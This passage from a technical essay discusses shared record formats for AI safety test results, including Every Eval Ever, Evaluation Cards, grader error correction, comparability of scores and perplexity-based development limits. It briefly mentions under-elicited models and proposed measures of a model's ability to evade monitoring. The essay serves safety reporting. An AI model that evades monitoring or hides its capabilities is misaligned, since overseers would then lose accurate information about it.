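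This makes the list of necessary uses the most important choice in the design, and Beck expected people to fight over it. The layer may not be able to support applications left off the list. For example, an insurer might want the cost of each failure, and an academic might want every transcript. If the designer agreed to both, only developers who kept both could take part.

Making a field compulsory strengthens a layer, and so does requiring developers to fill it in accurately. Beck gives an example from HTTP, the protocol for fetching web pages, where a web server can label a page with how long browsers may reuse a saved copy. If the labels were always accurate, applications could depend on them. But operators have generally found it easier and cheaper not to keep them accurate, so browsers sometimes show out-of-date pages. A field for the number of attempts in an AI test could also be inaccurate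 unless somebody checks it.

Requiring checks also reduces the number of ways a common layer can be implemented. The Grid, a system for sharing computers and storage among institutions, required every user and resource to have a certificate from an approved authority. Beck argued in the 2016 draft that the Grid would have had more possible implementations without this rule, though he left open how much the rule had hurt it. A reporting layer that accepted only results signed by an outside reviewer would similarly exclude developers who could not get a signature. The designer could instead make the signature optional and let each reader decide whether to accept results without it.

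Beck also recommends simplicity, meaning only one way to do each thing, and generality. He thinks the Internet came to support so many unforeseen applications because its designers provided a few general building blocks instead of a feature for each application they had in mind. Counts of correct, refused and wrong answers are building blocks of this kind. They have far more uses than a verdict of "passed" because readers can combine them into scores that the designer never thought of.

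### Where private graders and elicitation belong

Clark's test for open interoperation requires open definitions from the application down to the spanning layer, but not below it. In safety reporting, the application is a claim, such as "this model cannot break into a company's network". If the spanning layer is a result record, the developer's raw logs, databases and computing systems lie below it and can stay private. The record may still need to mention some of these systems, because the same model can give different results on different providers' systems, as Batzner and colleagues point out.

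A private grader is harder to place. Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 practice break-ins, and its grader counts 4 successes, just under the developer's limit of 5. The grader counts a break-in only if the model managed it without a hint. If it also counted break-ins that took one hint, the total would be 11. The record's "successes" field is openly defined and contains the number 4, but whether the model is under the limit depends on a rule that readers cannot see.

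The grader lies between the spanning layer and the application in terms of what the claim depends on, even though it runs before the translator writes the record. Clark could ignore the lower layers because they do not alter a packet's contents, but the choice of grader changes both the number that arrives and what it means. The grader therefore does not belong below the spanning layer with the logs, and a proprietary service in its position fails Clark's test.

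The same applies to elicitation. A score of 4 out of 100 supports the claim that a model cannot do a task only if the testers made a serious effort to get it to succeed. Goemans and colleagues include a separate claim in their argument that the testers did not under-elicit the model. Readers cannot assess that claim if the elicitation method is entirely secret.

### Publishing a grader's error rate

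The best reply is that readers do not need the grader itself. The record could name the type of grader and state how often it makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how readers could use this information when the grader is an AI model. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it counts as failures. The corrected score is:

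true success rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the values Lee and colleagues use as an illustration. If it reports that a model succeeded on 40% of dangerous tasks, the corrected rate is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or about 17%. A reported rate of 30% would mean no real successes, because the grader wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes.

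To find the two numbers, the developer has people grade a sample of the same answers and compares their decisions with the grader's. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with these error rates, a reported score of 30% and a very large test, about 200 human-graded answers would narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. The developer could publish the error rates and the sample size without releasing the grader or its instructions.

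However, a grader's error rates can change with the model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI graders mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. Fiedler summarised each grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. On mathematics, the other grader, Gemma 4 31B, had similar J values for the two models, 0.67 and 0.64.

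The correction formula also divides by J, so a poor grader magnifies other errors. With a J of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the reported score becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected one. In the biology case, Fiedler found that applying one model's error rates to both models could reverse the comparison, producing a confident finding that the better model was worse. A common record would therefore need the grader's error rates on answers from the model under test, rather than a general figure for the grader.

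An error rate is also informative only if readers know the rule that the human graders followed. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, and assume that the human graders either agree or have a set way to resolve disagreements. In the break-in example, people who did not count hinted successes would find the private grader almost perfect, while people who did count them would find that it missed more than half.

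Once the rule that defines success is published, developers can keep the grading software that applies it private. Similarly, the Internet's IP standard is public, but router makers can keep their own code secret.

The reply works less well for elicitation, which has no comparable error rate. Human graders can establish whether an answer was right, but nobody has a reference figure for what a model could do with the best possible prompting and training. Later testers may show that earlier testing fell short by getting more out of the model, but no test can rule out further capabilities. The record can still list the tools, number of attempts and extra training that the testers used. Beyond that, Goemans and colleagues recommend that the developer document its elicitation and submit the report, along with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. They also suggest cautious thresholds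 to allow for later improvements in elicitation. Even a thorough review has limits, because a hostile government may have private training data that the testers lack.

### The problem with bare conclusions

A designer could avoid all these details by putting the common layer higher and sharing only conclusions. Each developer would publish a line such as "no serious cyber risk" and could keep its graders and elicitation private. Developers could supply this very easily, but Clark's argument about quality of service counts against it.

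A layer that carries only conclusions has the same defect as IBM's proposed layer over TCP and SNA, which gave applications no way to ask the network for prompt delivery. One developer might write "no serious cyber risk" after giving its model a single attempt at each task with no tools, while another might write it after ten attempts with tools and extra training. The two entries would look the same, and a reader who wanted the more demanding test could not recognise it or request it through the layer.

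Readers cannot make up for weak testing afterwards either. Beck observed in 2016 that the Internet's designers could leave the detection of lost or damaged data out of IP without losing any applications, because the computers at each end could do that work. But if testers made one attempt instead of ten, the reader usually cannot make the other nine, because they have no access to the version of the model that the developer tested.

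If the record of a test includes the number of attempts, the tools and the training, a regulator or a customer can set a minimum and reject results that fall below it, which would give developers a reason to do better tests. The details would not by themselves make anyone test harder, just as IP does not speed up a slow network. If the record included only conclusions, anyone who wanted to set a minimum would have to get the details some other way.

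These arguments favour the result record as the main narrow point. It is low enough to include a test's conditions and high enough to accept results from many private harnesses. Of the other candidates, Inspect could be one of many tools that supply records, and safety cases could cite records as evidence, much as Internet mail runs on top of IP.

The record should not require a verdict or a threshold, because that would exclude exploratory tests such as Sequitur's simulated laboratory work. It also should not require counts from every kind of test, since experts who spend days probing a model produce a written judgement rather than counts.

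## Writing the common record and translating private results into it

Every Eval Ever is a working example of a result record, though its designers built it for AI tests in general, not specifically for safety. It has a format for results, translators that convert results from other software into that format, and a public database on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Batzner and colleagues describe it as a translation layer above existing harnesses. In Clark's terms, the format is the spanning layer, and the translators work just below it.

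About 40 researchers gave structured comments on the format and about 110 gave informal ones. The designers kept a field only if at least one harness or published result already included it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. That rule favours details that people already publish.

### Five blocks, few of them compulsory

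Each record is a JSON file, a plain-text list of named fields that programs can read, and covers one run of one model. The source block lists the organisation behind the result, its relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result came from running the test or from a document. The model block lists the model's name and where it ran, either on a company's online service (the "inference platform") or in software on the tester's own machines.

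The configuration block contains settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. If the model used tools, the block can also list them and any limits on time or messages.

The results block has an entry for each score, with its range, its uncertainty and whether lower is better. The last of these matters because a score of 0.31 is poor on a coding test but may be good on a test of toxic language. A result can also be a level, such as Low, Medium or High, which the format stores as a number with a list of level names.

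The last block is an optional companion file with a line for each question, including the prompt, the model's answer and its score. A rival format, OpenEval, makes these question-level results the core of the record. *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* describes its public archive of more than 225,000 test questions and 8 million responses. Researchers can use the archive to study individual questions, but publishing everything is unsuitable for a test whose questions would help someone make a weapon.

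Every Eval Ever requires the format version, a run identifier, the record's creation time, the source, the harness, the model and at least one result. Each result needs the test's name, the origin of its questions, the score and the information needed to interpret it. If the questions are private, the developer can enter their origin as "other". Everything in the configuration block is optional. Even developer C in the earlier example, who saves only a percentage, could complete a valid record.

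### How the translators work

Batzner and colleagues provide translators for three widely used harnesses: Inspect, Stanford University's HELM, and lm-eval-harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Volunteers have added about 15 more, mostly for public leaderboards.

Inspect keeps a run in a single log, but the translator still has to interpret parts of it. A log may give the model as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", which includes the hosting service but not the exact version. If the data stored with the model's answers contains a fuller name, the translator writes "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". If an AI model graded the answers and the log identifies it, the translator also copies the grader's name and instructions.

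HELM stores each run in several files. The translator for HELM needs at least four of them and takes the overall scores from a fifth, without which the record may have none. The lm-eval-harness translator has to reverse a field, because the harness stores whether a higher score is better and Every Eval Ever stores whether a lower score is better.

These conversions are close to what a router does when it swaps headers, but others involve a guess. When a question in an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score, the translator enters zero and marks the answer wrong. That would understate the model's ability on a mathematics test and make the model look safer than the log justifies on a test of dangerous knowledge. Someone reading the file could mistake the missing score for a failure.

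None of these translators would work on a private harness with its own log format. The harness's developer would have to write a new translator, and outsiders could not check how it treated missing scores unless the developer published the code.

### Checking, correcting and changing records

Before a record enters the database, a program checks that the required fields are present, that each value is of the right type, and that choices come from the permitted list. It also warns of likely duplicates. Contributors can run the check on their own machines before submitting. The program would reject a record with no score, but it would not detect a false score.

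Accepted records are permanent, so that anyone can repeat an earlier analysis. To correct a mistake, a contributor files a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a short reason for the retraction. Under these rules, readers could see both the original and corrected scores in a case like OpenAI's misconfigured health test.

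If someone disputes a record, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite the other side to submit its own record. They do not rule on which of two valid runs is correct. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general knowledge test from two harnesses, and the maintainers keep both. Batzner and colleagues present these rules as a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution when they wrote.

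Anyone can propose a major change to the format. The community discusses the proposal in public, and the maintainers accept, amend, defer or decline it. They aim for consensus but can decide by majority, in which case they record the dissent. Existing records remain valid under the version of the format they were written in. This avoids a simultaneous upgrade like the one that replacing IP seemed to require, but tools that read the records have to handle several versions.

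The format is still unsettled. The July 2026 *Review summary* from the EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind the project, lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2, counting replies. The most discussed field was the metric identifier, with nine comments.

### What people leave blank

In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results from 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% of them came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. The database shows that one format can hold results from many sources, but it is weaker evidence that developers can translate their private logs into it, since most of the database's contents were already public.

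Batzner and colleagues calculated how often contributors filled in each field, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the test questions | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

These averages give a small format as much weight as a large one. If every result counts equally instead, the inference platform is unknown or missing for more than 98% of results, because the largest sources rarely include it.

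The project accepts partial records to keep valuable data in the system, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Beck's trade-off applies here too. Stricter requirements would mainly exclude old results, because in many cases nobody can now recover the settings.

The drawback is that a developer can submit only a score and still have a valid record. Blank fields are also ambiguous. If the list of tools is empty, the model may have had no tools, the person who filed the record may not have known which tools it had, or the developer may have wanted to keep them secret. The July review proposed clearer guidance on when to write "unknown", but left open whether that value suits every kind of field.

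### Evaluation Cards

Instead of rejecting incomplete records, a designer can show readers what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that does this. It combines results from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and details of the models, and presents them in a technical view and a plain-language summary. It also calculates four signals:

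| Signal | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether temperature and maximum answer length are present, plus the plan and limits for tests of tool-using agents | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark and its reporting are filled in | Measures whether information is present, not whether it is good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and which risks the benchmark relates to | Relies on testers to state their own relationship to the developer |
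| Comparability | Whether reports on the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and in which settings | Uses one cut-off for every test and ignores chance variation |

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results, which they grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only 1,763 combinations, or 3.5%, had all the settings that the reproducibility signal checks for. If Every Eval Ever had required those settings, it would have excluded nearly everything in this collection.

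The typical benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled in. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with.

Developers' own reports were less detailed than outsiders'. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs that had both kinds of report and found that outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers' included 0.0%. Some of that gap may come from how volunteers collect data, because a person copying scores from a company's table can miss settings described elsewhere in the document. Still, the result shows that developers' settings are not reaching the common format.

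The signals carry no grade or pass mark. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* states that a published score is a claim, and that an empty field means the developer made no claim. The site never estimates missing values, and it keeps developers' results separate from outsiders'. Each model's page also shows the share of its results with a well-documented setup. The EvalEval Coalition's guide for companies, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, gives the example of a model with 14 of 39 results documented (36%). Publishing this share gives developers a mild incentive to disclose more, though low figures are common enough that they may not embarrass anyone.

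When a model has several results on the same benchmark, the site's summary view shows the median, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. The median is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. Suppose three testers report 20%, 25% and 60% on a hacking test, and the third tried much harder to draw out the model's ability. The summary would show 25%, although 60% is better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. The technical view gives the full range.

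### Shared names for models and tests

Combining records is of little use if nobody can tell which ones concern the same model. Every Eval Ever asks contributors to write names as developer/model, but it lacks a complete register of approved names. Its list of the most tested models treats "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 results) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 results) as different models, and does the same with "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro". Its total of 22,235 models is therefore probably too high.

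Evaluation Cards handles this with a table of aliases that links "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to stable identifiers. It classifies tests by five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several of them, the single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the metric. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH". The full path shows that this is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A similar entry could link the three names for SecureBio's virology test, with separate branches for the one-answer and every-answer versions.

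Every Eval Ever can store a fingerprint for each question, calculated from the text of the question and its reference answer. Two testers can then find the questions they have in common even if they numbered them differently.

Safety testing needs more exact model names than those in the community catalogues from which Evaluation Cards takes model details. The contributor guide's examples for OpenAI and Anthropic models include dates, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", but its Gemini examples do not. The catalogues list models that people can download or use online, so an internal version without safeguards would not normally appear in them. SecureBio, for example, got very different results from two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two versions need separate identifiers. Only OpenAI could have assigned them, because outsiders cannot see when a developer changes an unreleased model.

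### Whether frontier developers submit records

Developers and outside testers can use Every Eval Ever on the same terms. Both fill in the same fields and differ only in how they describe their relationship to the model. The EvalEval Coalition's guide, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, says that organisations receive a verified mark if they submit through their own Hugging Face account. It also describes a tool that copies scores to a model's page on Hugging Face. The model's developer can hide an outsider's result there, but the original record stays in the Every Eval Ever database.

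There is little sign that the leading developers take part. Batzner and colleagues list the organisations that results came from in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list, and Google DeepMind accounts for 108 of about 228,000 runs. Google DeepMind may not have submitted even those 108, because the format does not record who submitted a result. A reviewer raised this omission in July, and another participant replied that a contact for the data would become required.

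The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a later count on the project's website, classes 8% of 134,652 combinations of model, test and metric as first-party, meaning that the developer ran the test. That figure does not show how many records developers submitted either, because a volunteer may have copied a first-party score from a model report.

### Two developers and one biology test

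Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both run the same private test of 200 multiple-choice questions on problems in virology experiments. Alder's harness stores one row per question and marks 118 correct, 52 wrong and 30 refused. Birch's harness stores ten attempts at each question and counts the question as correct if any attempt was right, which gives 142 correct and 58 wrong.

Alder's translator divides 118 by 200 and writes 0.59, and Birch's divides 142 by 200 and writes 0.71. Both then add the other required fields, and Alder's also copies two settings.

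| Field | Alder's record | Birch's record |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 0.2.2 | 0.2.2 |
| Run identifier | virology-200/alder/alder-4/1780272000 | virology-200/birch/birch-large/1780444800 |
| Record created, in seconds since 1970 | 1780272000 (1 June 2026) | 1780444800 (3 June 2026) |
| Source | Alder, own test run, first party | Birch, own test run, first party |
| Harness | alder-internal, version 7 | unknown, version unknown |
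| Model | alder/alder-4 | birch/birch-large |
| Test | virology-200 | virology-200 |
| Origin of questions | Other (private) | Other (private) |
| How to read the score | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better | Accuracy from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Score | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Temperature (optional) | 1.0 | Blank |
| Maximum answer length (optional) | 4,000 tokens (word fragments) | Blank |

Both records are valid, and a reader would probably conclude that Birch's model is better at virology. The private logs and internal reports contain other possible explanations for the gap:

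| What a safety reader needs | Alder | Birch | Place in the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Build of 3 May | Build of 20 May | Only as part of the model's name |
| Safeguards during the test | On | Off | No named field |
| Refusals | 30, counted as failures | None | Optional per-question file |
| Attempts at each question | One | Ten, any correct one counts | Optional |
| Tools | None | Literature search | Optional |
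| Extra training to draw out ability | None | Two weeks | No named field |
| Threshold | 60% | None | No named field |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Cannot rule out serious help to an attacker | No named field |

Alder's model refused 30 questions because its safeguards were on. Without those questions, its score is 118 out of 170, or 69%, which is close to Birch's 71% and above Alder's own threshold. Birch also gave its model more attempts, a search tool and extra training, so Alder's model might do better than Birch's under the same conditions, but neither record contains enough information to tell.

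The Evaluation Cards signals would not reveal the problem. Alder's record would pass the reproducibility check because it has the two basic settings, although no outsider has the questions or the build of 3 May. Birch's record would fail. The comparability signal, as Reuel and colleagues define it, flags differences between reports on the same model, so it would give no warning about two different models, even though a regulator might well want to compare them.

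### Adding what safety results need

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. The safeguards field could be a choice between on, off and partly on, with a short description. The model snapshot could be a separate required field in safety records, so it no longer depends on how a company names its models. The threshold and the conclusion should be optional fields. A developer could already enter "High" as a level in the results block, but that would present a judgement based on several tests as the score on a single test.

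Elicitation is harder to record because it has no natural unit. The format has places for tools and attempts, but "two weeks of extra training" could mean many things. A written description would be more informative than a number, though programs could not easily compare such descriptions. The format also has a place for an AI grader's name and instructions, but not for its error rates.

Results also need context. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the uses it should inform. STREAM has similar criteria, as well as some on the performance of human experts. Every Eval Ever has no dedicated place for a human comparison, so contributors have entered 545 results with "Human" as the model name.

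Assuming a single model in each record will also cause trouble. For example, a virology test of Fable 5 can include answers from Opus 5 to questions that were redirected to it. In the July review, a participant asked about systems that route work between models, and another replied that support would come when the format became more modular. Batzner and colleagues also acknowledge that the format only partly supports tests involving several agents, images or sound.

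Developers could put any missing information in the format's free-form "additional details" fields. A proposal from Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, would use Every Eval Ever as its basic format and put Drupal's own information in those fields. That works within one project because its members can agree on names, but competitors may use different ones. Alder might write "safeguards: on" and Birch "mitigations: none", and a program could not match the two entries even though they describe the same thing.

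Safety testers would therefore have to agree on the new fields' names and permitted values, including separate values for "none", "unknown" and "withheld". The procedure for adding the fields is simple, because the maintainers can approve additions without a full review if they do not break existing records. The maintainers could make the new fields compulsory only for records labelled as safety results, so that someone submitting a mathematics score would not have to fill them in.

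## Checking whether two results can be compared

Even when two developers fill in every field of a common record, their scores can measure different things. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the general knowledge test MMLU with different harnesses, the software that runs the test. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, written for Hugging Face, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2023) found that the harnesses used the same multiple-choice questions but different methods to determine which option the model had chosen.

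HELM had the model write its answer and checked for the letter of the correct option. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each option and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. A model might write "B" when asked for a letter but assign a higher probability to the text of option C. Neither method is a mistake, so no correction can turn one score into the other. A reader who knew the name and version of the harness could tell that the scores may differ, but would need a description of the scoring method to know why.

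### Running the same test again

Batzner and colleagues checked how closely a second run matches the first with the same harness. They took the HELM team's published results for three models on 14 tests, reran the tests on their own machines, converted both sets of results to the Every Eval Ever format and compared the scores question by question.

On one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the two runs had no questions in common. Both followed the same HELM recipe, but the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe picked different examples. On a reasoning test, the published records contained only empty answers from the model Pythia, each scored as zero, while the local run produced real answers with low scores. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, which is what Batzner and colleagues would expect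 from the randomness in how models choose words.

The empty answers are the most worrying case for safety. In a test of dangerous knowledge, blank answers caused by a fault would look like a lack of knowledge. Reporting the number of empty answers alongside the overall score would reveal the fault. Every Eval Ever can store a fingerprint for each question. These fingerprints would have revealed the mismatched listings, and a developer could publish the fingerprints without publishing the questions.

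Two scores can also differ by chance alone. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. By the usual formula, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Each model would have to answer roughly 600 questions to reduce that margin to 4 points. Fewer questions would be enough if both models answered the same ones and the records included the result for each question.

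A model may also have seen the questions before. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher without being more capable. ISED recommends that testers keep some questions private and use them as a control. If a model scored 90% on the public questions and 70% on equally hard private ones, the 90% would be weak evidence of how well it would handle new problems. Readers couldn't see this difference if the record gave only a single combined score.

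### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hacking task on each attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer could truthfully report either 20% or 89%. The lower figure is more useful to a customer who will run the model once and rely on the result, while the higher one better reflects the chances of an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

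The 89% applies to a whole test only if the tasks are equally hard. Here are three ways in which a model could average 20% on one attempt:

| How the model reaches 20% | Score on one attempt | Share of tasks solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| It has a 20% chance on every task | 20% | 89% |
| It has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest | 20% | 50% |
| It always solves one task in five and never solves the others | 20% | 20% |

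A reader who has only the average cannot convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score, but can work out the range that score must fall in. The same is true in reverse. The model from Birch, the imaginary developer, got 71% on a virology test with ten attempts at each question, so its score with one attempt could be anywhere from about 12% to 71%. Alder's model got 59% with one attempt, so it might be far better than Birch's or somewhat worse.

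To see the problem, a reader needs to know the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. A developer might count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, average all the attempts or take the most common answer. Every Eval Ever has an optional field for the number of attempts, and the metric's name can indicate the rule, as "pass@1" does for a single attempt. The reader also needs to know the temperature, because at zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so nine more attempts add very little.

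If developers publish the outcome of every attempt, readers can do the conversion themselves. For example, if a model solved a task in two of ten attempts, the chance of finding at least one success among three of those attempts picked at random is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8), or about 53%. Developers that want to keep their questions private could still publish the number of successes for each question.

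### The effect of the scaffold

When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on the scaffold. Batzner and colleagues compared agents that used the same model with different scaffolds. On CocoaBench, a set of tasks for digital assistants, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex cost less and was faster on average.

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. On this benchmark, Claude Code was a cheaper scaffold than CORE-Agent for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But switching to Claude Code made one model substantially more accurate and the other less accurate, so no fixed correction for the scaffold could work for both.

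Testers who want to compare models therefore have two imperfect options. They can run every model in the same scaffold, which may suit one developer's model better than another's. Or they can let each developer use the scaffold that works best for its model, in which case the score applies to that combination of model and scaffold. For dangerous capabilities, the second option is usually more informative because an attacker would also look for the best combination. The record would need the scaffold's name and version and the limits on time and spending, since a scaffold that costs less per attempt allows more attempts on the same budget.

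### Perplexity and its units

Measuring perplexity requires no scaffold, grader or repeated attempts, but two perplexity results still may not be comparable. A lower perplexity means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for each token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average.

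For example, if a model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next a probability of 0.25, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8.

The average depends on what the tester divides by. Batzner and colleagues give figures for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
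|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

Each model's total before division is the same in both columns, but the per-word figures are higher because there are fewer words than tokens. The figures imply that Llama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produced about 1.28 tokens per word, while OPT's produced about 1.05. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. Part of Llama's apparent lead comes from cutting the text into smaller pieces, which are easier to predict one at a time.

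Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns users to account for the tokenizer whenever they compare models. When *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusted many models' scores to a common tokenizer, perplexity rose by 8% for DeepSeek V2 and by as much as 21.6% for the Mixtral models.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

The choice of unit became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, so a measure of prediction should track progress even when nobody knows which abilities will appear next. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although they show competitors where the company stands.

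In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. These figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He suggests that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

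OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately endorsed the idea. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only with adequate safeguards in place. The Next Web's report on their statement, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, gives perplexity as the suggested measure.

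### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets them out:

1. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.
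2. Developers can change the number by adjusting how they train the model or how they format the test.
3. A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The evidence for the missing stage is strong. These are some of the figures that oaoage reproduces for OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's index of general capability beside the loss:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
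|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest index score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

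According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted its index from a public one by the research group Epoch AI and added many private tests, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders can see that Anthropic's index and the loss disagree, but they cannot recalculate the index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If it also held for the leading private models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold for them, especially if the limit led developers to put more effort into later training.

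Perplexity could still be a useful field in a common record. Kaplan also wants shared measures, but he objects to relying on only one. According to oaoage, Anthropic proposes combining several, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would be harder to standardise than loss, because each needs its own tests and graders.

### What two developers can compare on private text

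OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so their loss values can't be compared directly. A model with a loss of 0.70 at one company may be better or worse than a model with the same loss at the other, because some code is easier to predict. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the curves, which show whether each company's loss is falling and whether the fall has sped up.

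Differences between tokenizers affect even the steepness of the loss curves. If one company's tokenizer makes 30% more tokens from the same text, its loss per token is lower by a factor of 1.3, and so is the yearly drop in that loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard.

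The adjustment is correct, provided that both companies use the same text. Suppose a file of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens for one model, with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and 325 tokens for another, with an average loss of 0.65. The first model predicted the file better, because its total loss is 250 × 0.80 = 200, against 325 × 0.65 ≈ 211 for the second, even though the second has the lower loss per token. Dividing both totals by the 1,000 bytes puts them in the same unit and keeps the correct order.

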